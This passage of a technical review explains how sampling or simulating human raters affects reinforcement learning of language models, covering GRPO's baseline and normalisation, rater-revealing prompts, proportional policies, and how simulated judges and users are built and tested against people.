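Methods like GRPO subtract a baseline $b$ from each reward, so one rollout contributes $(r_z(y)-b)\,s(y)$. If $b$ is fixed, the variance of this contribution, summed over the parameters, has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_y\big[(\bar r(y)-b)\,s(y)\big]}_{V_{\text{answers}}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}_z(r_z(y))\,\|s(y)\|^2\big]}_{V_{\text{raters}}}$$

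$V_{\text{answers}}$ would remain even if every type scored every answer. $V_{\text{raters}}$ comes from the draw, and it is zero when the types agree.

Scoring with all $K$ types removes $V_{\text{raters}}$ but costs more per rollout, so the same budget buys fewer rollouts. Let $c_{\text{gen}}$ be the cost of generating an answer and $c_{\text{score}}$ the cost of one score. For a fixed budget, one draw per rollout gives the less noisy gradient when

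$$\frac{V_{\text{raters}}}{V_{\text{answers}}}<\frac{(K-1)\,c_{\text{score}}}{c_{\text{gen}}+c_{\text{score}}}$$

If there are 20 rater types and scoring an answer takes as much compute as generating it, sampling one type per rollout is better than scoring with all 20 as long as $V_{\text{raters}}$ is less than 9.5 times $V_{\text{answers}}$. With three types, that limit is below 2 times $V_{\text{answers}}$, no matter how much compute scoring takes.

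The summary example is far beyond that limit. If the policy writes each length equally often and $b$ is the overall average reward, $V_{\text{raters}}$ is 192 times $V_{\text{answers}}$. Types A and B disagree by 4 points about short and long summaries, while the mean rewards of the three lengths differ by only a third of a point. A developer should therefore have all three types score every summary. Drawing one type per rollout makes more sense when there are many types that mostly agree, or when the prompts in a batch vary so much that covering more of them matters more than scoring each answer precisely.

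A middle course is to draw $m$ types per rollout and average their scores. If the draws are independent, the best $m$ is about $\sqrt{V_{\text{raters}}\,c_{\text{gen}}/(V_{\text{answers}}\,c_{\text{score}})}$.

Using one rater for the whole run would also remove the noise from sampling raters, but the policy would then learn that rater's preferences. The choice of rater can have a large effect even when all raters follow the same instructions. In the medical experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used a single written rubric, the trained policy's HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on which model judged the answers. No judge was best on every theme of the benchmark.

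### Classifiers trained on one person's label at a time

The best experimental evidence on sampling comes from classifiers. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared a classifier trained on one randomly chosen annotator's label per image with one trained on the full distribution of labels. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images that many people sorted into ten categories. For the first classifier, they drew one label per image at the start of each pass through the data.

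They prove that the two methods have the same expected loss. The variance that a draw adds to the gradient, measured at the classifier's outputs, is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$. It is 0 for a unanimous image, 0.18 for a 90–10 split and 0.5 for an even split between two labels.

| Training labels | Loss against all annotators' labels (lower is better) |
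|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.510 |
| One random label, redrawn every pass | 0.505 |
| Majority label | 0.728 |

The small difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. When the researchers kept only 5 labels per image, random labels did slightly better than the distribution of those five, at 0.560 against 0.586. Random labels also did better with 10, 25 and 50 labels, but with five runs per setting, none of the differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

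Redrawing the labels was essential. The loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546 when the researchers kept each drawn label for 5 passes, and to 0.669 when they kept it for 50. A language model may train on each prompt only once or twice, so it can't rely on later passes to correct an unrepresentative draw and has to average across similar prompts instead. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found that going through each image's labels in a fixed shuffled order worked as well as drawing them at random. A developer could likewise rotate through rater types, so that each gets exactly its intended share of the scores.

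*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the distribution of annotations is a far better training target than any single annotator's vote. This is true when the same vote is used as the label throughout training, but the CIFAR-10H results show that the harm from using single votes largely disappears when the vote is resampled during training.

The evidence from text classifiers is more mixed. In *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026) combined several classifiers of abusive, hateful, misogynistic or offensive language, training each member either on randomly selected annotators or on one particular annotator. Random selection gave lower cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly predicted probabilities fit the labels, on all four datasets. On the dataset with 670 annotators, most of whom had labelled only a small part of the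 data, cross-entropy was 0.509 with random selection and 0.651 with one member per annotator. But one member per annotator gave a smaller average gap between predicted and actual label shares on the two datasets where six or eight people had done all the labelling. These results also depend on how the method weights and combines its members, so they don't isolate the effect of how annotators were selected.

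A classifier and a policy learn different things from the same randomly drawn annotators. The classifier's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the annotators' shares, so it learns to predict 60% and 40% when they split 60–40. If a policy gets 1 point for agreeing with a randomly drawn annotator, the majority's answer averages 0.6 points and the other answer 0.4, so without a KL penalty the policy would always give the majority's answer.

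### When GRPO's division changes the winner

Subtracting the answer group's mean reward, as GRPO does, is harmless here. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard argument that if an answer's reward depends only on that answer, the other answers' rewards carry no information about it, so subtracting their mean reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update. This remains true when one randomly drawn rater scores the whole group, because it is true for each rater separately.

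Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a different effect. Suppose one randomly drawn rater type scores every summary in a large answer group that has equal numbers of each length.

| Type drawn | Standard deviation | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.70 | −0.98 | −0.39 | +1.37 |
| B | 1.70 | +1.37 | −0.39 | −0.98 |
| C | 0.47 | −0.71 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Average advantage | | −0.10 | +0.21 | −0.10 |

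Medium now wins, although it has the lowest mean reward. Type C's scores range only from 0 to 1, and the division scales them up, so C's mild preference produces advantages as large as those from the strong preferences of A and B.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that the same effect occurs in a different setting. They train a model to forecast events and score every forecast in an answer group against the same outcome. The outcome corresponds to the rater type because it is random and shared by the whole group. For large groups, they show that dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each outcome's weight by approximately $1/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores when outcome $k$ occurs. In the summary example, this raises type C's weight from 33% to 64% and lowers the other two to 18% each. The weights shift as the policy changes,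 but type C keeps more than half of the total as the policy moves from equal thirds to writing only medium summaries.

If we instead draw a new rater for every rollout, a large group of answers contains scores from all rater types, so every advantage is divided by the same number.

| Method | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per answer group, with division | −0.10 | +0.21 | −0.10 |
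| New rater per rollout, with division | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.07 |
| Either kind of draw, without division | +0.11 | −0.22 | +0.11 |

When a new rater is sampled for each rollout, short and long summaries are ahead again, as they are under the mean. But the individual advantages are very noisy. A short summary gets +1.79 if type B scores it and −0.79 otherwise, while the average advantage that training has to pick up is only +0.07.

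This fix needs large answer groups. With four answers per group, the division still favours medium even when every rollout gets a new rater, giving it an average advantage of +0.19. This happens because many small groups contain no score of 4, and in those groups a score of 1 earns a high advantage. With 16 answers, medium's average advantage falls to about −0.09, and the ranking matches the mean scores again. With only two answers, the division keeps only which one scored higher, so training counts wins and ignores the strength of raters' preferences.

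Leaving out the division removes the difference for any group size. With either kind of draw, training then follows the gradient of the mean reward, apart from a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two of its variants, including Dr. GRPO, which drops the division. It also concludes that the division changes the objective and the baseline doesn't.

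Experiments with random outcomes support this. Ye and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation made forecast probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the model's top choice was right. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), an earlier study of yes-or-no outcomes, found that models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while models trained with two algorithms that omit this division were well calibrated. Neither experiment used raters who disagreed, but both used a random draw that the policy couldn't see.

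The division also makes updates noisier by inflating trivial differences in reward, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when a learned reward model scored them, but made little difference in mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong.

One argument for keeping the division is that, without it, a type that uses the whole scale has more influence than a type that scores cautiously, even if both care equally. *MO-GRPO* (2025) addresses the same problem for policies trained on several reward functions, with an algorithm whose result doesn't depend on each function's scale. Sampling one rater per answer group and keeping the division similarly evens out the types' influence. A developer who believes that type C's narrow range is only a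 scoring habit might want this, but should choose it deliberately, because it replaces the mean with a different aggregate.

Without the division, the choice between the two kinds of draw affects only the noise. Which is noisier depends on how the raters differ. If some raters are more generous than others, a shared rater is less noisy, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the generosity. A shared rater also avoids the problem Wang and colleagues raise about treating all scores in an answer group as coming from one set of preferences. If raters differ in taste, a shared rater is noisier, because the whole group pushes the model towards one type's favourite, and these pushes cancel only over many groups. In the summary example, with 16 answers per group and the same total number of rollouts, the variance of the gradient is six to seven times as large with a shared rater as with a new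 rater for each rollout.

### Prompts that reveal the rater

Hiding the rater's label from the policy doesn't help if the prompt gives it away. This can happen whenever the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. The probability of drawing type $z$ is then $p(z\mid x)$ instead of $p(z)$, and the policy learns to maximize

$$\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,r_z(x,y)$$

When a rater type is sampled for each rollout, the expected reward is a weighted mean over rater types, computed separately for each prompt. The policy is never given a rater label, but it learns to use any feature of the prompt that predicts who will score the answer.

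Even a weak correlation between prompts and rater types can greatly change what the policy writes. Suppose type B writes 40% of the prompts that use British spelling, and types A and C write 30% each. On those prompts, short summaries have a mean reward of 1.6, long ones 1.2 and medium ones 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that writes each length equally often, the trained policy answers 98% of these prompts with a short summary, compared with about half if there were no correlation. Yet 60% of these prompts come from types that score short summaries 0.

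This is implicit personalization, arising from training meant to treat everyone alike. Some of it is harmless or useful, as when the policy learns that people who ask for "the gist" want short answers. But training also rewards using a spelling habit as a cue, because both predict the score.

With simulated raters, a developer can simply draw the type independently of the prompt, so that every type scores answers to every kind of prompt. When people rate answers to their own prompts, the developer can instead multiply each reward by $p(z)/p(z\mid x)$. In the spelling example, this scales type B's scores by 0.83 and the others' by 1.11, which restores the original mean. But the developer has to estimate $p(z\mid x)$, and the weights become large and noisy when a type rarely writes a certain kind of prompt. Reweighting can't correct for a type that never writes that kind of prompt. To check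 whether the prompt reveals the rater's type, the developer can train a classifier to predict one from the other. If the classifier does better than guessing the most common type, the policy can probably learn to predict the type too.

### Conversations with a simulated user

The type is even harder to hide when a simulated rater also plays the user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with GRPO on conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user. The simulator and the models that judged each conversation were given a goal taken from a real conversation, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely, but the assistant saw only the messages. In one version, the researchers also drew a persona at random for each conversation, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers.

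Suh and colleagues wanted the assistant to infer the user's goal, since real users rarely state everything they want at the start. But if the same persona writes the messages and determines the score, the assistant can also infer the persona's tastes from the messages. After a conversation history $h$, the policy's best reply maximizes the expected score $\sum_z p(z\mid h)\,r_z$, and each user message sharpens $p(z\mid h)$.

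Suppose the simulator for type B writes curt messages 80% of the time, and the simulators for A and C write them 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one curt message raises the probability of type B from 33% to 67%, and two raise it to 89%. Even after the first message, a short summary has an expected reward of 2.67, compared with 0.67 for a long one.

Training strongly rewards this inference. In the summary example, the best policy that doesn't know the type averages 1.33 points, while one that always gives each type its favourite length averages 3. Training can therefore also reward the policy for asking questions or trying out a reply to find out the rater's type, if the conversation allows it. This is the first approach, a steerable policy, with the conversation as user context, except that the developer hasn't chosen which kinds of context the policy may use.

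A developer who wants real rater sampling in conversations can draw one rater type to write the user's messages and, independently, another to score the assistant's replies. The assistant then can't infer the scorer's type from the messages. But some scores will make little sense. For example, a scorer that loves detail may mark down the assistant for following the simulated user's request to be brief. The scorer therefore needs to know the user's stated goal and to apply its own preferences only to matters the user has left open.

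### Drawing a type after deployment

A developer could also pick a rater type at random each time a user makes a request, and give that type's favourite answer. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship. The developer can implement it by giving a steerable policy a random type instead of real user context. This rule spreads answers across types, whereas sampling in training steers the policy towards answers with the highest mean reward across types.

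| Policy | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater sampling in training | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.33 |
| Random type for each request | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| Always medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the type at random produces short, medium and long summaries a third of the time each, so the average is 11/9, or about 1.22 points. That is below the mean-trained policy's average, but type C raters now get their favourite summary in a third of their requests instead of almost never.

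Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want policies to be proportional in this way. They point out that without a KL penalty, if 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% the other, both standard RLHF and Nash learning always give the first answer. A tiny shift in opinion would reverse the policy. Random dictatorship would give each answer about half the time. It also limits what a population group can gain by misreporting its preferences, because a group's favourite never appears more often than the group's share of the population.

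Random dictatorship depends on how many people have each answer as their favourite, which can't be determined from anonymous comparisons. Suppose half of the raters rank the summaries long, medium, short, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair of summaries then ties. The same happens if half rank them medium, long, short and the other half rank them in reverse. The data are identical, but medium is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the raters' favourite in the second.

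Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper bound. Everyone whose favourite is answer $y$ prefers it to each alternative, so the share of such people can't exceed the answer's worst head-to-head result:

$$u(y)=\min_{y'\neq y}P(y\succ y')$$

Their policy gives each answer $y$ with probability proportional to $u(y)$. If raters in the summary example always choose the length they score higher, and choose either with equal probability when the scores are equal, the bounds $u(y)$ are 1/3 for short, 2/3 for medium and 1/3 for long. The policy then produces 25% short, 50% medium and 25% long summaries. Each type's favourite appears at least three quarters as often as it would under exact proportionality, and the average reward is 1.17.

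In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF beat a random choice of film in 78% of comparisons, while Kim and colleagues' proportional method did so in 60%. But under RLHF, some people's favourite film never appeared. Under the proportional method, each film's share of the outputs was at least 49% of its share of first choices. A setting in the algorithm lets a developer trade a higher win rate for more proportional outputs, or the reverse.

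The results for language models are weaker. On invented questions about favourite colours, a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained for proportionality gave the worst-served colour about 9% of its fair share, compared with 0% for direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On ordinary instructions, the worst-served style of answer got 50% of its fair share instead of 38%, and the worst-served level of expertise got 14% instead of 13%. A language model sorted the answers into those categories, which added noise.

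Proportionality also reflects only raters' first choices. If 5% of people love an answer and everyone else finds it harmful, the model still gives that answer 5% of the time, whereas optimizing the mean could rule it out. When people differ only in harmless matters of taste, users get variety but can't rely on getting what they want. Proportionality is easier to justify when the model speaks for a population, for example when it suggests names or answers a survey in the public's place.

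### Matching a stated distribution

If a developer already knows how often each answer should appear, they can train the policy to reproduce those frequencies. Instructions alone don't achieve this. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a 68% probability. The model could usually describe such distributions correctly but couldn't sample from them.

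GRPO needs a separate reward for each rollout, but whether frequencies are right is a property of many rollouts together. If every rollout gets the same score for the group's overall fit, subtracting the group's mean leaves every advantage at zero. Arabi and colleagues instead reward each rollout by

$$2\,\big(q(y_i)-\hat p_{-i}(y_i)\big)$$

where $q$ is the target frequency of its answer and $\hat p_{-i}$ is the answer's frequency among the other rollouts. If an answer should appear half the time but makes up 80% of the other rollouts, it gets −0.6.

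The model trained on draws from urns and on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers from many countries, with the target percentages in the prompt. On new prompts of both kinds, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show. It removed 61% to 72% of this error on book preferences, a task the model hadn't trained on. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 2.1 points.

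The size of the answer group matters here too, because each rollout's reward now depends on the others. Gao and colleagues show that with two rollouts, GRPO only rewards choosing the more popular answer. Each rollout's reward is twice the target share of its answer, minus a penalty of 1 if both give the same answer. The penalty is meant to encourage variety, but it lowers both rewards equally, so it cancels out when GRPO compares them.

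Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each rollout with its effect on the whole group's reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer GlobalOpinionQA questions as a randomly selected adult from a given country, then measured the squared distance between the model's answer distribution and the survey's on 510 new questions. The distance was 0.20 before training.

| Method | 2 answers per group | 4 | 8 |
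|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With two answers per group, the model trained with GRPO settled on a single answer to nearly every question and ended much further from public opinion than the untrained model. Larger groups reduced GRPO's error, but it remained more than twice that of Team-GRPO. Arabi and colleagues' reward also fails with two answers per group when GRPO subtracts the group mean, but the distortion shrinks as the group grows, and they used groups of 64.

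Both experiments used questions with a short list of possible answers, so the researchers could count how often each answer appeared. Free-form answers rarely repeat word for word. To match a distribution over them, a developer would need a way to judge when two texts are similar, which Arabi and colleagues leave for future work.

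## Building simulated raters and testing them against people

Training a policy takes far more scores than people can supply. Each training run by Suh and colleagues used about 100,000 simulated conversations, so a developer who wants a particular type of rater in every conversation usually simulates that type with a language model. To build these simulated raters, the developer chooses the rater types, estimates each type's share of the population, prompts or fine-tunes a model to stand in for each type, and compares the models with human judgements that were not used to build them.

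A simulated rater can act as a judge, which scores answers, or as a user, which writes the human side of a conversation. A simulated judge's errors go directly into the reward, while a simulated user's errors change the conversations the policy is trained on. One model can fill both roles, but doing well in one doesn't guarantee doing well in the other. For example, a model can write like an impatient person but fail to predict which answer that person would prefer.

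### AlpacaFarm's noisy judges

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built an early pool of 13 simulated judges by varying the underlying model, the prompt format and the examples in the prompt. For training, they also flipped a quarter of the judges' choices at random. A thousand comparisons cost $6 with simulated judges and $300 with crowdworkers. Without the random flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth crowdworker did (66%).

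The pool was meant to reproduce the way policies get worse when they train on people's choices for too long. Policies trained on the noisy pool also got worse, while those trained on a single GPT-4 prompt did not. But the noise also made the pool a poor source of rewards. People preferred the policy trained on it to a reference model 43% of the time, no better than the 44% before reinforcement learning. Training on the single GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, and training on human choices gave 55%.

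None of the 13 judges represented a particular kind of person. The pool imitated the inconsistency of human choices but not the lasting differences in taste that a developer needs to model rater types.

### Choosing the types

Many developers define types by demographics because the labels are easy to collect. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographics with two other ways of describing a rater to a model: a sample of the rater's past ratings, and a value profile, which is a short description of the rater's values that another model writes from those ratings. They measured how much each description improved predictions of the rater's other ratings.

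Past ratings helped most on the four largest datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chats and moral judgements. The best value profiles kept more than 70% of that benefit. Demographics generally added little, except on the political survey, where party affiliation predicted answers so well that demographics beat value profiles. Combining demographics with value profiles usually worked best.

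*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports a similar result from *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which fine-tuned models to behave as individual annotators and found that demographic features were not enough to predict their judgements. In a simulation of survey respondents, *ExpertIVS* (2026) found that demographics added little once the model had a description of a person's values.

Sorensen and colleagues also used value profiles to find rater types. Their algorithm starts with 100 candidate profiles and computes how well each one predicts each rater's known ratings. It then picks the small set of profiles that predicts ratings best overall when each rater is assigned to their best-fitting profile. Raters don't need to have judged the same items, and a new rater can be assigned to a type after a few ratings.

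Grouping raters into two types kept 60% of the usable information in their past ratings of toxic chats and 51% for political opinions. On both subjects, eight types did about as well as a separate profile for each rater. Types kept less of the information on hate speech and moral judgements, so a handful of simulated raters may be enough for some subjects but too few for others.

### Setting the shares

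A developer with rating data can count how many raters belong to each type, but those raters may not resemble the users. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) instead estimate weights from public survey totals. They put the survey's questions to a pool of simulated respondents, fit weights that make the pool's combined answers match the real totals, and check the result on questions left out of the fitting.

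In the summary example, suppose people always choose the length they score higher and split evenly between equal scores. In a survey, 45% prefer long summaries to short ones and 65% prefer medium to long. Type A and half of type C choose long over short, while types B and C choose medium over long. The only shares that fit are 35% for A, 45% for B and 20% for C. With these shares, 55% of people should prefer medium to short, which the developer can check with a third question.

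Across 14 waves of a US survey panel, the mean squared error on held-out questions was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Errors of that size matter because, although short summaries have a mean reward of 1.8 and long ones 1.4 with the fitted shares, moving just 5 points from type B to type A would make them tie. Different mixes of simulated respondents can also reproduce the same totals, so a good fit doesn't prove that the weights are the real shares.

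Giving a model many personas doesn't by itself produce the right proportions of answers. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 personas built from survey answers, film reviews or shopping histories, 1,000 from each source. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, these populations picked the public's most popular answer on 67% to 77% of the questions, allowing for statistical ties. But their answer shares were further from the public's than those of a simple baseline without personas.

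On one question about same-sex relationships, 55% of people chose the most popular answer and 35% chose the second most popular. Of the 1,000 simulated respondents, 998 chose the most popular answer. If a developer drew judges from the simulated respondents, the view held by 35% of people would have almost no effect on the reward.

### Personas that caricature a group

Even with the right shares, a persona may misrepresent its group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open-weight models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, either with no profile or as a person of a given gender, age, race or education. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings, $p$, with the ratings given by real members of the group, $q$:

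$$s(p,q)=1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big|\sum_{j\le k}p_j-\sum_{j\le k}q_j\Big|$$

The score is 1 when the two distributions match perfectly and 0 when they are at opposite ends of the scale. It can show a mismatch that average ratings hide. One Reddit comment in the data attacks male politicians for telling women what they can do with their bodies.

| Ratings of the comment | Not offensive | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
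|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama 70B, judging as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

With the profile, the model assigned a probability close to 1 to the comment being harmless, although one of the four women found it very offensive. The model's similarity to the women's ratings rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

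Four people can't represent women in general, but across 7,210 texts the researchers found that profiles moved the judges' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes made it worse. Averaged over all groups, profiles seemed to make little difference to instruction-tuned models, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Without a profile, the judges matched White, college-educated annotators best, so leaving it out didn't make them neutral either.

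*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that simulated nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people described themselves with more wording that marked them as members of their group, and that their descriptions varied less. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas weren't in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. However, simulated opinions were closest to real survey answers for Black personas and furthest off for White ones. Stereotyped wording and inaccurate opinions are therefore separate problems, and the groups that a model represents worst depend on the task.

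Personas can also change a model's judgements too little. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) gave personas to language models judging search results. Most models' judgements stayed close to those of an ordinary judge, and agreement with people did not improve consistently. A pool of such judges would supply nearly the same reward on every draw, despite their different personas.

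### How a caricature gets into the reward

Suppose everyone prefers a detailed explanation to a simplified one by 1 point, and a quarter of the population is over 65. The developer prompts one judge to score as a person over 65. Because of a stereotype about older people, this judge prefers the simplified explanation by 4 points. The judges for everyone else are accurate.

Rater sampling trains the policy towards the mean, which is now $0.25\times4-0.75\times1=0.25$ points higher for the simplified explanation. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that initially gives each explanation half the time ends up simplifying 92% of the time, although every real user would prefer the detailed one.

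The policy never sees anyone's age, so hiding identities from it doesn't help. It simplifies its answers for 30-year-olds too, so a test comparing its treatment of young and old users would find no difference. If the judge's stereotype concerns only certain subjects, such as phones or medicines, the policy gives everyone condescending answers on those subjects.

Random errors tend to cancel over many rollouts, but a judge that caricatures a group errs in the same direction every time. Overall accuracy can easily hide this bias. Here, a randomly drawn judge agrees with the people it represents 75% of the time, which looks respectable beside AlpacaFarm's 65%.

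### Judges that report a split

Instead of simulating each type, a developer can train one judge to predict how a population would divide. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, fine-tuned models to state the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer answer B to answer A. When they had only one choice per comparison, they used GRPO with the reward

$$R=1-(p-y)^2$$

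where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of raters prefer B, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average. Stating 0.5 earns 0.75, and stating 1 earns 0.70. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true split, even though it never sees more than one choice per comparison.

Gemma-2-9B had a mean squared error of 0.107 when it reasoned before stating its confidence, and this training reduced the error to 0.076. The typical error fell from about 33 to 28 percentage points. Part of the remaining error is noise, because the target splits came from only ten votes each. With the same total number of votes, one vote on each of 50,000 comparisons worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000.

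The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash with randomly sampled personas, not from people. The experiment shows that a judge can learn a distribution, but that distribution may contain the personas' caricatures. On a separate dataset with human labels, the fine-tuned judge agreed with people 73% of the time, but this doesn't test the accuracy of its percentages.

A calibrated judge is most useful for computing a population aggregate. For example, averaging its probabilities over random alternatives gives an answer's Borda count. But a 50% split doesn't show which types of rater are on each side or how strongly they feel, so a developer who wants to protect one type still needs a judge for that type.

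### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues provide the best evidence on how simulated users affect the trained policy. They kept the starting assistant, the judges and the training algorithm the same and changed only the simulated user. Each simulated user was built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

In the simplest version, the researchers prompted a model to play a user with a given goal. In the second, the model took over after a real user's first message. The third added a randomly drawn persona, such as someone who is impatient, asks side questions or types carelessly. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

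The assistants were tested on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, each with its own checklist. An assistant wins a comparison by meeting more checklist items.

| Simulated user in training | Wins over the initial assistant | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| The same with sampled personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
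| Fine-tuned on real chats | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The initial assistant met 51.1% of the items. Personas contributed little of the improvement over plain role-play. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained with only a real first message, a difference within the margin of error. Fine-tuning helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

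A larger model didn't reliably improve role-play. With personas, moving from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B raised the win rate over the initial assistant from 60.0% to 63.3%, which wasn't a significant gain. Larger fine-tuned simulated users did better, with win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without writing more like a real user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write.

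They also ran a study in which 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. Participants preferred the assistant trained on plain role-play to the initial one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Participants preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulated user 58.1% of the time. The study didn't include the persona version, and all the assistants were small models working in English.

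When the assistant trained with a plain role-playing user talked to that same simulated user, the judges scored it 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training. With the fine-tuned simulated user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 82.5. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also did at least as well as the others with role-playing users it had not encountered in training.

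Suh and colleagues gave every conversation in an answer group the same persona. An impatient user may lower the score of a good reply, so if personas differed within a group, GRPO would partly reward the assistant for being assigned an easy user. Their personas changed only how the user wrote, while the judges stayed the same. If the persona also sets the judge's preferences, sharing it across the group can change which answer training favors, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation did in the summary example.

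### How closely simulated users match real ones

Simulated users produced by ordinary role-play are too cooperative. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. With simulated users built for the purpose, the completion rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. The paper also cites earlier work in which handwritten instructions produced exaggerated behaviour that varied with the underlying model, so telling a model to be impatient can make it exaggerate impatience.

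*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an automated search for more realistic personas. A language model repeatedly revises a program that writes persona instructions, and the search favours versions whose simulated users resemble real ones in 19 features, such as message length, politeness and how often they push back. The distributions of these features overlapped with those of real users by 79% on average, compared with 56% for the ordinary simulated user. Because each feature was compared separately, the figure doesn't show whether the features occur in realistic combinations.

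Sixteen people then read customer-service conversations and judged whether a human had written the user's messages. They identified the evolved personas as human 80.4% of the time, real users 80.0% and the ordinary simulated user 46.5%. But personas can score well on the measure that guides the search and still behave differently from real users. In WildChat conversations, the classifier used in the search gave evolved personas and real users almost the same score, 0.99. On a separate comparison of average behaviour, the personas scored 50% and real users 81%.

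Training on conversations with these personas raised an agent's success rate with real people from 29.5% to 36.4% and reduced unwanted actions from 18.6% to 10.2%. The gain in success could be partly chance, because there were only 239 chats in total.

Simulated users also drift out of character, as when a simulated patient with depression suddenly becomes cheerful. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) check whether each message fits the persona and the earlier messages, and whether the conversation still implies the right answers to questions about the persona. Training on these checks reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. This makes a simulated user more consistent but not more accurate, because a caricature can also be consistent.

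### An acceptance test before training

Before training on simulated raters, a developer should test how well each one agrees with held-out people of the type it simulates, and check the worst type as well as the average. Each simulated rater should match its own type better than it matches other types, and better than the same model does with no persona. Agreement between two real people of that type is a sensible reference for how high the simulated rater's agreement can go. If agreement is 65%, 100 held-out choices measure it to within about 9 points and 400 to within about 5, so developers need to deliberately recruit people from small types.

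Agreement among simulated judges is no substitute for testing them against people. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judges with personas agreed with one another on all of a few prompts tailored to particular users, but agreed with people only half the time. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the judges were likely to agree, and people agreed with each other just 40% of the time, so the sample mainly shows that judges can be unanimous and still disagree with people.

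To test the shares, the developer predicts how the whole population will divide on comparisons left out of the fitting. The prediction should roughly match the real percentages and identify the more popular option. In an example from Łajewska and colleagues, the simulated population favoured the less popular option, even though changing only 8% of the simulated answers would have made them match the human distribution.

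Last, the developer checks stability by rebuilding the raters with a different underlying model and persona wording, then testing the trained policy against the new set. Suh and colleagues' plain role-play would fail this test. Phan and colleagues' simulated user did well: agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine simulated users not used in training. However, different models can share a stereotype, so a policy that passes still needs a trial with real people.

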